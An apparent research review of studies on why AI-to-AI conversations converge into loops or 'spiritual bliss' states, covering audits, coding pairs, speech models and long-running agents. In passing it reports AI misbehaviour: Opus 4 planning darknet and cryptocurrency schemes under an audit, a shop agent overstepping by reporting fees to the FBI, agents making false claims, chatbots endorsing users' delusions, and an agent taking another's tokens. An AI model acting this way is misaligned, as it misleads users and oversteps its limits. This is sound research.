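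When the researchers combined the ban with the topic of climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing to the end and didn't loop. The instances discussed how a climber's body swings away from the wall like a barn door, and how turning the hips lets the supporting arm stay straighter. Late in the conversation, they traced chains of small failures, such as a hand so overloaded that the climber has no time to correct a foot, as precisely as GPT-5.2 normally discusses protocols. Three runs gave roughly similar results.

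| | Open-ended seed | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | Systems and frameworks (five seeds) | A repetition loop about gym grades (one transcript) |
| Ban on usual habits | Ordinary talk, then a decision procedure by turn 22 (one transcript) | Climbing throughout, in an analytical style (three runs) |

The combination is the best evidence here that an instruction can keep a closed loop going without new information, but the evidence is thin. If the ban made no difference and one of the four climbing runs happened to loop, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the run without the ban.

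The ban may also have worked because it led both instances to speak as climbers, an effect its writers didn't intend. They described how their hands slipped and their favourite ways of recovering, and they could always add another attempt on the wall. Without the ban, they spoke as assistants with no user, who had little to do except offer help and wait for the other to supply a problem. The climbs were invented, so all this detail came from the model's weights, which fits the earlier estimate that a conversation uses only a tiny part of the information in them.

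### One model plays the user

In another variation, aryaj and colleagues asked one instance to play a human user. If conversations converge because neither side has a problem to bring, the instance playing the user could pretend to have one. The researchers expected this to weaken the tendency to reach the usual endpoints, because it makes the conversation more like the ones assistants normally have.

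Grok's user character began with a boring day at work and a question about pivot tables. Several turns later, the two instances were discussing fantasy football, a boss fight in the video game *Elden Ring*, beer and a synthwave playlist. The conversation covered more subjects than most closed loops do because the character kept producing events to react to, including a cheap four-pack of beer and a victory over the boss. But it kept returning to the same few subjects, and both instances ended up writing in capitals with strings of emoji.

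Claude's user also had a spreadsheet to deal with, but the conversation turned into one of the long farewells that Claude models often produce. The instances said goodbye, exchanged heart emoji, said goodbye again, and finally described a laptop closing. The role gave Claude a more natural way to leave, but the program had no way for it to end the conversation.

These are single transcripts, so they show only what can happen. They suggest that a role can supply some of the events that would otherwise come from a human life. But the invented events come from the same model as everything else, and nothing checks them. For example, Grok's user counted 62 deaths before beating the boss but later mentioned 78.

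### Six other instructions for the same agents

Kong and colleagues tested instructions on a larger scale. They replaced the "infinite space" prompt with six alternatives and left the rest of the simulation unchanged. Four of them supplied a subject, a background or an explicit demand for variety:

- *History topics.* The agents could discuss only subjects from before 1900. Before writing, each agent had to list what the conversation had already covered and choose something that differed in at least three ways, such as century, region or type of evidence.
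- *Scholar biographies.* Each agent received a detailed profile of a real scholar: Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making, Judea Pearl, who studies causation, or Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics.
- *A demand for new subjects.* The agents had to treat their memory as "a blacklist, not a seed" and start again if they noticed repetition.
- *A research brainstorm.* One agent proposed ideas, one criticised them, and one kept rival ideas alive. The instructions told all three not to converge.

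One of the other two conditions put the agents in a shared workspace with tables and whiteboards, and the other gave them contrasting personalities (one attentive to sensations, one to structure and one to stories). Each condition ran for 200 rounds, three times per model, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. The biography condition used only GPT-4-mini and Luna.

The table gives the range of estimated changes from the standard prompt across models. It names each model whose change was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

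| Prompt | Change in distance from the opening | Change in distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| History topics | −0.039 to +0.056 | −0.127 to −0.010 (Luna) |
| Scholar biographies | −0.069 to −0.034 (Luna) | −0.117 to −0.090 (Luna) |
| Demand for new subjects | +0.019 to +0.089 | −0.054 to 0.000 (Luna) |
| Research brainstorm | −0.112 to −0.024 (Luna, Phi-4) | −0.215 to −0.062 (GPT-4-mini, Luna, Phi-4) |
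| Shared workspace | −0.012 to +0.081 | −0.198 to +0.027 (Luna, Phi-4) |
| Contrasting personalities | −0.086 to −0.014 | −0.199 to −0.077 (DeepSeek-V3, Luna, Phi-4) |

All the reliable changes were decreases, and the largest came from the brainstorm, which had the most elaborate instructions against convergence. In Phi-4, the brainstorm reduced the average distance from the opening by about two thirds.

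Part of this follows from supplying a subject. The brainstorm prompt casts all three agents as AI researchers, so every run is about AI research from the first round. Three groups given this topic will resemble one another more than three groups that each find their own. Each group will also stay closer to its opening, because the opening is already on the topic. Neither result shows that the agents ran out of ideas within AI research.

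The history prompt raises a different problem. It asks for an unrelated subject in every message, and the researchers measured whole intervals of 10 rounds, which contain at least 30 messages. Suppose any two messages have a cosine similarity of c, and an interval's embedding is roughly the average of its n messages. The similarity between two intervals is then

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.3 and n = 30, this comes to 0.93. So two messages would be 0.70 apart, a large difference in meaning, while two intervals would be only 0.07 apart. Agents that followed the instruction perfectly, moving from silk taxes to whaling to church bells, could score lower than agents that discussed one subject for 100 rounds and then switched to another. The prompt also imposed a fixed layout with four headings, which makes messages look more alike. A Vendi score for single messages would be a better test,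 but the regressions for these prompts cover only the two distances.

The prompt demanding new subjects did better than "no reliable effect" suggests. All four models moved further from their openings, and for GPT-4-mini the estimated increase of 0.089 was about three quarters of that model's usual distance from its opening. The researchers tested each model separately, with three runs per condition, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. The four estimates average 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.019 if the models' errors are independent. This is some evidence of a real increase, but it needs replication because standard errors from so few runs tend to be too small and this was the most successful of six prompts.

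If the effect is real, an instruction that contained no information produced it. Telling the models to find another subject may work better than penalizing familiar words did.

Conversations about AskReddit questions narrowed slightly even though their topics came from outside. The Vendi score fell for all four models, by between 0.006 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.023 for GPT-4-mini.

### Bliss after the task

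Nobody specified what would count as finished in the brainstorm or the climbing conversations. Claude Opus 4 had more definite aims in Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations, which gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Another model acted as an auditor and tested how it behaved. Opus 4 entered the spiritual bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions.

"Most" of the open-ended conversations ended in spiritual themes by 30 turns, which is the right baseline for the rate with an assigned task. If "most" means more than half, the rate with a task was at most about a quarter of the open-ended rate, even though conversations with a task could run 20 turns longer.

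So tasks seem to make the bliss state much rarer, but they don't rule it out. It's less clear whether conversations can enter it while a task is still under way. Bowman, who led the evaluations, explained on X in May 2025 that the conversations ran for a fixed number of turns, and that once the auditor had finished its assigned task, it would start to talk more open-endedly with Opus 4. Some of the 13% may therefore have entered the bliss state only after the task was finished.

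In one example from the system card, an auditor tried to draw dangerous reward-seeking out of Opus 4, which began with a plan for a network of darknet nodes and cryptocurrency transfers. Midway through, Opus 4 wrote that they had fulfilled the system's purpose by fully understanding it. It ended with the single characters for "one" and "emptiness" and a few lines about a gateless gate. The bliss came after Opus 4 had declared the matter settled, which is the same order Bowman and Fish described for ordinary topics.

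The two sets of conversations differ in more than the task. In the open-ended ones, both sides were Opus 4 with similar instructions, while an auditor has its own aim and often starts out adversarial. A hostile partner might delay bliss even with no task. Bowman also recommends using an auditor with weaker safeguards and letting it write the other model's instructions and invent the results of that model's tool use. These conversations could therefore include what looked like feedback from the world but was the auditor's invention.

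### Ten thousand turns on one program

Code seems a good subject for keeping a conversation moving, but only if the models find out whether their program works. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models don't find out.

The researchers paired a "designer" agent with a "programmer" agent and gave them one task, "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", in the programming language C. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) The designer made suggestions, and the programmer replied with code. The 12 pairs came from seven families of open models, and each pair could continue for up to 10,000 iterations. The researchers compiled the code only afterwards, so the agents never learned whether it ran.

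Only one pair, two instances of DeepSeek-R1, started with a correct program and kept it to the end. Three other pairs started with one but lost it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations and never recovered it. The remaining eight never produced one.

Eight of the 12 pairs echoed, meaning the agents repeated themselves or each other, for between 29 and 9,730 iterations. Even the successful pair repeated itself for 7,655 iterations, mostly giving instructions for compiling and running the program it had already written. Two instances of Gemma 3 stopped working on the task and ended with "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!", much like models given no task.

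Other pairs kept programming but switched to other programs. Only 28% of the topics in the conversations were Fibonacci programs. Another 25% were about binomial coefficients, and 25% were about header files, which C programs use to load standard functions. The designer usually started the drift by bringing up a related topic. Giving the agents a definite task therefore did not guarantee that they would stay on the subject.

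The study covers only one task, which the researchers chose partly because agents could extend the game indefinitely, and each pair ran only twice. Thousands of messages cannot fit into 4,096 tokens, the limit that the study describes as enough to retain the full history. If that limit applied to what the agents read, many may have been working without their earlier code or even the original request. Some of the models were small, with as few as 3 billion parameters, so newer models might keep a correct program for longer.

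The successful pair needed a way to stop, because it had solved the problem in the first iteration and had nothing to do in the other 9,999. Models are often bad at recognising for themselves when to stop. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) reports on pairs of agents that generated counselling sessions, which normally have a clear ending. The agents saw the complete history but often missed the natural place to finish, and many sessions ran to the maximum number of turns.

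### Feedback as a source of information

If Basu and colleagues had shown the agents the compiler's output after every iteration, the agents would have had sustained and useful external input. Basu and colleagues cite work by Kjellberg and colleagues in which models with access to a compiler were significantly better at producing programs that run, because they could repair their errors.

The compiler's output follows entirely from the code and the rules of C. In principle the models could have worked it out themselves, so it contains no information about the outside world. In practice they make mistakes they don't notice, and neither agent would have written the error messages that result. The compiler also rejects a broken program every time, even one that a designer might praise.

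How much a check can contribute depends on how uncertain its result is. If a program has a probability p of passing a test, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. An error message carries more, since it also locates the fault. But once the program works, every further test gives the same answer, and the agents are back in something very close to a closed loop. A task with a single solution can supply information only until the models find it. A game against an unpredictable opponent, or a business with changing customers, can go on supplying it.

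The check also has to be relevant to the goal. In the Fibonacci study, Llama 3.2 paired with itself and Qwen 3 paired with itself wrote C code that always compiled, but neither pair ever produced the required game. A compiler would have reported no errors at any step. To bring them back to the task, the pairs would have needed a test of whether the program was a Fibonacci game.

A conversation partner can provide a weaker kind of feedback. In a negotiation, for example, a refusal shows that an offer was too low. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares two formats for conversations with a goal. One is the usual exchange of assistant and user messages. The other resembles tool use, with each of the model's messages treated as an action and each reply as an observation to reason from. Across four environments and two models, the tool-use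 format improved the main results, and the models reused fewer phrases from turn to turn. The other party replies in both formats, so the improvement probably comes from how the model uses the replies rather than from extra input.

None of these studies compares the same models on the same task with and without real feedback while measuring the range of what they say. The evidence so far suggests that a topic mainly changes what a conversation converges on, and that a task delays convergence until the models finish it or drift away from it. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, tighter instructions meant weaker attraction, which also suggests that constraints can limit a model's tendencies without any new text. The climbing conversations with the ban are the only case here that might show convergence being prevented, and they may have ended too soon for it to appear.

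Equally isolated models behave very differently under different instructions, which is a problem for the claim that isolation is sufficient, at least over a few dozen turns. It is less of a problem for the permissive version, which predicts that a model's usual tendency will return once the task no longer occupies it. That is roughly what happened with Opus 4. But the permissive version fits these results only if instructions can restrain the tendency, as outside text can, and then a lack of input is only one of several ways to release it.

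Tasks also change which kinds of convergence are worth preventing. Two models that spend 50 turns on the same bug have converged on one topic, but that isn't a problem if they fix the bug. In the Fibonacci study, the DeepSeek-R1 pair was the most successful and also one of the most repetitive, so measuring only the variety of its messages would have made it look like a failure.

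## Experiments with tools and human turns

Two models need a *tool* to see a compiler's error message. A tool is a function that a model calls by writing a request in a set format. The program running the conversation carries out the request and usually adds the result to the model's history. A web search adds text that people wrote, and a code tool adds the output of a program, so both supply external input. A tool that ends the conversation supplies none. Researchers can use it to test whether models converge because they have to keep talking, but not whether they converge because they lack input.

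Even an exit tool adds some text, because the models read its description at every turn. That text can change the conversation if it brings up the idea of leaving.

### Exit tools and a human in disguise

In some runs for *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang gave paired Claude models four tools for ending the conversation, each with a deterrent. One came with an instruction never to use it. According to their descriptions, the others would kill puppies, cost $10,000, or make an intern run across the building to unplug the model. Sonnet 4.0 once called the forbidden shutdown tool, but no model called any of the other three.

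Zhang reports that conversations settled into their usual patterns faster when the tools were present, and that the models wrote more guardedly. Zhang did the work in a weekend and gives no counts of runs or turns, so the difference could be chance. In some of the runs with tools, Zhang also told the models that they worked for a company, that useless conversations were bad for business, and that they had to end this one. That instruction alone might make the models exchange farewells. Because of the deterrents, these runs also don't show what models do when they have a harmless way to end the conversation, which Anthropic tested with Opus 4.

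The program also let Zhang take over either instance's turn, without any sign to the other instance that a person had written it. In one run, Zhang suggested that the instances were wasting computing time in a needless loop. The instance of Sonnet 4.0 that had come to speak as a human user apologised and called the remark "inappropriate and inaccurate". The remark came from outside the conversation and was directly relevant, but it gave the instances nothing else to talk about, so its failure is weak evidence about what new material would do.

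Other interjections gave the models more to respond to. Posing as one instance, Zhang argued that the forbidden tool must be misconfigured, since no developer would supply a tool and then ban it. The other instance called this a rationalisation. Zhang then wrote messages for both instances so that they seemed to agree, but the next instance to write its own message still refused to use the tool and gave more careful reasons than before. These human turns changed the subject for as long as the argument lasted. Zhang did not measure whether they made the conversations more varied.

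Opus 4.6 often guessed, correctly, that a person had set up the exchange. Its instances addressed this person directly and offered to help with writing or code if the person sent a normal message. In one run, they repeated "hi" to each other as a greeting to the person. The guess added no outside text to the conversation, and the instances kept exchanging farewells as a performance for an audience.

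In another run, the instructions warned each instance about an impostor. Zhang, posing as a Claude, quoted a tool's description word for word. Opus 4.6 guessed correctly that Zhang was human, reasoning that only the experiment's designer could know the wording, though another instance with the same tools would have known it too. The guess did not break the loop either.

Opus 4.6 could also stay out of a loop for some time without outside input. In one run, its instances discussed whether a hot dog is a sandwich for more than 20 exchanges before they started saying goodbye. Because runs vary so much, measuring the effect of a tool or an interjection would require many of them.

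### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that gave two model instances a web search or code tool in some runs but not others, and none in which a person spoke at set intervals. Maiti and colleagues, who found that base models mostly ended in repetition, list outside intervention among unexplored directions.

A forum user called Ereshkigal read Anthropic's account of the spiritual bliss state and then spent three days taking the place of one of the two Claude instances in a conversation. The post announcing this gives no results and describes the work as observations without firm conclusions.

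Replacing one of the models with a person changes several things at once, so a controlled experiment would need more than one kind of human partner. Some people could talk about their own day, while others could respond only to what the model had written. If the conversations stayed varied in both groups, the first group's new material would probably not be the reason.

### Human speech that keeps arriving

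Experiments with speech models test more directly whether repetition loops require isolation. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied five models that listen and speak at the same time. They played each model one side of 40 recorded human conversations, for up to an hour. They counted a run as repetitive if two consecutive stretches of 32 words scored at least 0.30 for repeated four-word sequences.

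In one example, a model introduced itself as Alex from the Seattle area. At six minutes it was repeating "you go back to your normal life", and at 13 minutes it was producing gibberish.

The researchers also ran 40 conversations between each speech model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a synthesiser to read Gemini's replies aloud. These were closed loops, with no outside input except an everyday topic at the start. The table gives the number of repetitive runs out of 40, with the maximum length of a run in brackets.

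| Speech model | Recorded human speech | Gemini as partner |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 36 (60 minutes) | 35 (20 minutes) |
| Moshi | 26 (60 minutes) | 5 (20 minutes) |
| BayLing-Duplex | 22 (17.5 minutes) | 1 (17.5 minutes) |
| Lychee-FD | 15 (11 minutes) | 0 (11 minutes) |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0 (5 minutes) | 0 (5 minutes) |

Repetition loops occurred even with a steady supply of human speech, which contradicts the claim that they require isolation. BayLing-Duplex and Lychee-FD fell into repetition far more often with human speech than in closed loops of the same length.

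The likely reason is that a recording can't respond. The person on it was talking to someone else, whereas Gemini asked follow-up questions and had instructions to react to odd or repetitive remarks and gently change the topic. A model listening to a long monologue may also have little to add except "yeah" and "okay", which were among the words that models repeated most. A partner who responds, even another model, may therefore do more to prevent loops than recorded human speech.

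Kim and colleagues found that PersonaPlex and Moshi began producing gibberish almost as soon with conversational speech as with silence. Both models keep only the most recent part of the exchange in memory, normally the last four minutes. When the researchers varied the length of this window, gibberish began after about 2.7 windows with speech and 2.5 with silence.

Much of the trouble was technical. Both models depend heavily on the first entry in their memory, and the moving window eventually discards it. When the researchers kept that entry, gibberish disappeared, and the share of Moshi's runs without repetition rose from 35% to 90%. A penalty on recently used words removed the remaining repetition, and the human speech was the same throughout. A similar penalty did not widen the range of topics in the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied, but here it only had to stop the models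 from repeating phrases.

The researchers also tested directly whether a model's own recent words cause repetition. During the replays, they forced the models to say "purple", a word absent from the previous two minutes, and then let them continue freely for 20 seconds. After 32 forced uses, "purple" made up 28.4% of PersonaPlex's words but less than 10% of Moshi's. This is better evidence for the rereading explanation than the text experiments provide, because the researchers changed what the model had said and measured the effect. However, a test of one word's repetition over seconds doesn't show whether rereading also causes the loss of topics over hundreds of rounds. Text assistants also usually still have the start of a conversation in context, so these speech models' failure rates don't apply to them.

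### Simulated users and real ones

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models move from their usual character in ordinary chats, where a user responds to the assistant, but it used simulated users.

They had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. If a is a model's average internal activity when it answers as itself, and r is the average over the roles it fully adopts, the axis is the direction

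v = a − r

The researchers then projected the activity during each later reply onto v. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant character. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

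Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users, with invented backgrounds and assigned topics. These conversations were closed loops by the definition used so far, so they can't show whether drift occurs when outside text arrives. Lu and colleagues call for a study with people to check the results. Their comparison is still evidence about how topic affects drift, since equally isolated conversations drifted in some areas and hardly at all in others.

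Drift along this axis also differs from narrowing, because a model can leave its usual character and become more varied. But it may be related to the spiritual bliss state, because when the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, both began to write mystical, poetic prose.

Lu and colleagues also found that the content of a user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. If so, one well-chosen human turn could bring a drifting model back. However, messages in the same conversation tend to be similar. If the latest message is about code, the earlier ones probably were too, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the latest message from that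 of the whole conversation.

One of their examples is more direct. A user instructed Qwen to play a broker of insider trading tips, then began asking for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The model gradually returned to its usual range, and it refused a later request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Questions of the kind assistants normally answer seem to have been enough to bring the model back, even though they contained no outside information.

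*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of a very particular group, 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Every log contained discussion of subjects such as awakening, consciousness or metaphysics, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. These themes resemble those Opus 4 reached with no human present, even though people wrote nearly half of the messages in these logs.

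The logs are not a clear counterexample to the claim of necessity. The researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions and built their categories from recurring themes, so the logs would resemble one another to some extent whatever the chatbots did. Users often raised these themes themselves, and the study didn't measure whether the conversations narrowed. It matters less than usual that this group is unrepresentative, because a single clear counterexample would be enough to refute the claim.

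Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to estimate how long each side's influence lasts. A classifier marked each message that endorsed a delusion. In the researchers' model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and its effect fades from turn to turn. For the chatbot's next message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + 5.68U + 1.25C

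where U is the faded total of the user's earlier endorsements and C is the faded total of the chatbot's own. At each chatbot turn, U keeps 22% of its value and C keeps 76%, compared with 80% in the earlier example of a fading input.

A user's endorsement initially has about four and a half times the effect of one of the chatbot's own, but two chatbot turns later it has less effect. Averaged over all the chatbots' messages, their own earlier endorsements added 1.09 to the log-odds, roughly tripling the odds, while the users' endorsements added 0.24. If the same holds for other subjects, an occasional human turn would strongly affect the next reply but have little effect a few turns later.

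The estimates can't establish that, because the model counts only endorsements as influences. A user who expressed doubt or changed the subject might have a longer effect. A chatbot may also endorse a delusion several times in a row because the conversation is still about it, and the model would count this as the chatbot influencing itself.

### Copying the user, and users who echo the model

Outside delusional conversations, there is good evidence that a human turn affects how the next reply is written. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For a given word or type of word, the score is

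P(reply contains it | message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

If a chatbot used the word "budget" in 5% of all its replies but in 49% of its replies to messages containing "budget", it would score 0.44, which was ChatGPT's average for common nouns in English. Users scored 0.14 for copying ChatGPT's nouns. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users 0.035. ChatGPT copied more than its users did in every language, with no consistent change over as many as ten turns.

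A person who joins a conversation can therefore pull the next reply toward their own vocabulary. The noun scores probably exaggerate this effect, because a reply to a question about a budget almost has to use the word "budget", and ChatGPT's long replies give it more chances to repeat nouns. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are also old now.

An earlier experiment compared models' replies with what a person had said at the same point in a conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) replaced one speaker's later turns in existing dialogues with replies from 16 Gemma and Llama models. In 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, the models' replies had a significantly smaller share of words that weren't in the previous turn than the human replies did. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than base models.

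*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) finds that these models' replies share more sentence structures with the preceding turn than human replies do, but that the models do not show more conditional reuse. Some of the overlap may therefore come from structures that a model favours whatever the person writes, rather than from copying.

Copying also limits how much variety a person can add. If the person keeps returning to one subject in one style, the model is likely to follow, and the conversation may settle into the person's habits instead of the model's.

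A person who mainly repeats the model's ideas adds even less. Let X be the conversation so far, U the person's next message, and W the state of the outside world. Then

I(U; W | X) ≤ H(U | X)

The left side is how much the message reveals about the world beyond what the conversation already contained. The right side is how uncertain the message was, given the conversation. A predictable message therefore reveals little, such as the result of a test that a program was almost sure to pass. If the only possible replies are "yes, exactly" and "no", and the first has a probability of 90%, the reply carries at most 0.47 bits of information about the world. An account of the person's day has a much higher limit because the model could not have guessed most of it.

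In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many other conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A person had sent the text, but a model had written much of it. The chatbots also echoed their users, summarizing or restating what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages. When both sides mainly rephrase each other, a conversation can have almost no outside input even though a person is taking part.

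A message that only echoes the model can still influence it, because agreement encourages it to continue in the same direction. But most people probably add more than an echo. The users in Blevins's sample copied ChatGPT's nouns only slightly more than people copied one another in two sets of human dialogues, where the scores were between 0.10 and 0.13. An experiment with human turns would therefore need to measure both how many messages the person wrote and how predictable each one was.

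## Long-running agents in live settings

Some AI agents run for days or months and deal with real customers, websites and other agents. These projects weren't designed to test whether a lack of outside input makes conversations converge, but the amount of outside text the agents receive varies as people go to bed or a platform changes its rules. If the agents' conversations converge when they receive less outside text, the lack of input may be part of the reason.

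### A shop at night

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, got a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash. Both ran on the same model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius took orders from staff over Slack and could search the web, browse suppliers' sites and check the shop's stock. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back to Cash in a Slack channel for the two agents.

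Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic reproduces, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius replies with an "ultimate final confirmation".

Anthropic doesn't report what other input the agents received on those nights, how long the chats usually lasted, or whether the morning's orders ended them. The only duration available is 12 hours and 47 minutes, which comes from the agents' own messages. That may be the time since the first sale rather than the length of the chat, and the messages aren't reliable, since the agents also claim in them to have an infinite pipeline across four continents.

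Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, offers a hypothesis in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview. After the agents have talked to each other for a few hours, he suggests, "the context fills up with them rather than the external things", and the conversation converges on what the models are underneath, which he thinks is helpful assistants. This is the permissive version of the missing-input explanation, in which outside input such as orders and prices normally suppresses a tendency the models already have.

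The timing fits the idea that a lack of outside input causes convergence, because office staff presumably order fewer snacks at night. But nobody was awake to interrupt the agents either, so a chat that would have lasted ten minutes in the afternoon could continue until morning. People are also more likely to remember the nights that ended in talk of transcendence than the nights when the agents stopped after two messages.

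Claudius may have been getting outside input on those nights. It also had shops in New York and London, and if the London one was already open, its customers were at work from about 1 a.m. San Francisco time. But their orders didn't necessarily reach the conversation with Cash. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius ran as several parallel branches, each with the context for its own Slack thread and a little shared memory. One branch could therefore have handled orders while another talked with Cash about eternity. To find out whether a lack of input mattered, someone would have to check which messages each branch read and compare busy nights with quiet ones.

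The wording of the exchange suggests another cause. Each agent kept declaring the conversation finished, and each declaration prompted another reply. The long farewells in closed loops follow the same pattern, probably because models have to answer every message.

Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly rambling with "more aggressive prompting", which added instructions but no new information. Backlund also says that newer models have divided the work sensibly, with Cash running special projects and Claudius handling daily requests. Both changes suggest that the agents didn't need more activity at night to stay focused on the business. However, Anthropic kept changing the setup, so the cause of any one improvement is uncertain.

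An agent can also receive outside text every day that contains almost nothing new. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' earlier simulation of the same kind of business, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing down. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging a daily fee of $2. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime and, when no answer came, wrote increasingly frantic messages in capital letters. The charges were a steady outside input, but after a few days the agent could have predicted them exactly.

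### Agents left without a task

Claudius and Cash had a shop to run together. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) instead studied agents that each ran alone, without an assigned task. The system instruction told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that became its input for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations.

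Szeider ran six models three times each, for 10 cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents invented a project and worked on it. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Messages to the operator per run | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
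| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agents with the least human contact talked about themselves the least, contrary to what we would expect if a lack of human input pushed agents toward that topic. o3 made less than one request to the operator per run on average and always worked on projects. In one run it started with ant colonies, devised a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote code to test the variant, and found four bugs by tracing through the code, which it couldn't run. The Claude models had about eight exchanges with the operator per run and always wrote about themselves.

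The human replies probably didn't cause the introspection, because the agents chose when to ask questions and what to ask about, but the replies didn't prevent it either. When an Opus agent linked its own nature to Gödel's theorems, the operator challenged the connection, and the agent moved on to a theory of consciousness. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent fitted this to its existing theme by reflecting on how finite time creates meaning.

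Szeider's instruction may have encouraged that theme by telling the agents that they "exist in cycles" and describing their memory. The models also ran at temperatures of 0 to 0.2, which allow little randomness, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence of a stable habit than they would be at a higher temperature. Ten cycles are too few to show whether the projects would have ended in a loop.

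Longer runs do show loops. *Is this machine playing?* describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours and were allowed to choose what to do.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that after a few hours, an agent became less active and often fell into an idling loop. Whenever it stopped, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This message was outside input, but it was the same every time.

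Restarting the agent's session every hour helped. The agent kept its files, including notes it had written just before the restart, but lost the accumulated conversation. The restart removed text and added no outside information, which favours the idea that a long record of its own activity keeps an agent in a loop. However, this is a practical observation with no counts, and it seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that agents became more alike across runs when they lost access to older messages.

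Giving an agent material to read doesn't necessarily prompt it to act. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents records from public-service scenarios and left them free to act. The agents read records beyond the introductory files in 97% of these open-ended runs, but they produced a document or pursued a task of their own in only 19%. Overall, 80% of the runs were idle. When the agents had an explicit task, they produced a document in 86% of runs, although they read the records in only half.

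An intermediate instruction that named the files but set no task changed little. In 32% of the runs with records, the agents said they needed an instruction, compared with 1% of runs in a sandbox without records. Outside text seems to have made them wait for instructions. An idle agent hasn't necessarily converged on anything, but in these runs a lack of direction mattered more than a lack of text.

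A prompt can also give agents so much direction that having no task hardly matters. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats told five instances of GPT-5.6 to live as long as possible on a limited token budget and to watch a folder for tasks, but never supplied any. The agents left one another notes about cooperation, and in a second run one agent took 1,750 tokens from another. snats shows only a few runs, and the competition for tokens that the prompt set up shaped all of them.

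*OpenLife* (2026) followed agents in an open setting for longer and compared what they wrote unprompted with their conversations on the chat service Discord. Most of their activity was a reaction to someone else. Over time the agents became easier to tell apart, especially in their unprompted writing, which is evidence against the agents converging on a single endpoint.

It doesn't count against narrowing, because of how the measure works. For each text, let a be the average distance to the same agent's other texts and b the average distance to those of the nearest other agent. The *silhouette score* is

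s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.17. If each agent becomes more repetitive and a falls to 0.3, the score rises to 0.5, even though the agents are no further apart. A rising score could therefore mean that each agent is repeating itself more.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network with a very large number of AI agents, opened in January 2026. Only the agents can post, while people watch. Most agents wake every few hours, read the feed and decide whether to write something. Outside text can still enter through the agents' owners. The owners configure the agents in private files that don't appear on the site, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains. Many agents are also used elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

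Consciousness was one of the most popular subjects on Moltbook, so aryaj and colleagues tested whether long forum threads could lead agents to discuss it. They built a simulated forum from Moltbook's main prompts and a small part of its data. After about turn 20, the Claude agents were discussing consciousness, and they kept returning to the idea of the cosmos coming to know itself "one late-night conversation at a time".

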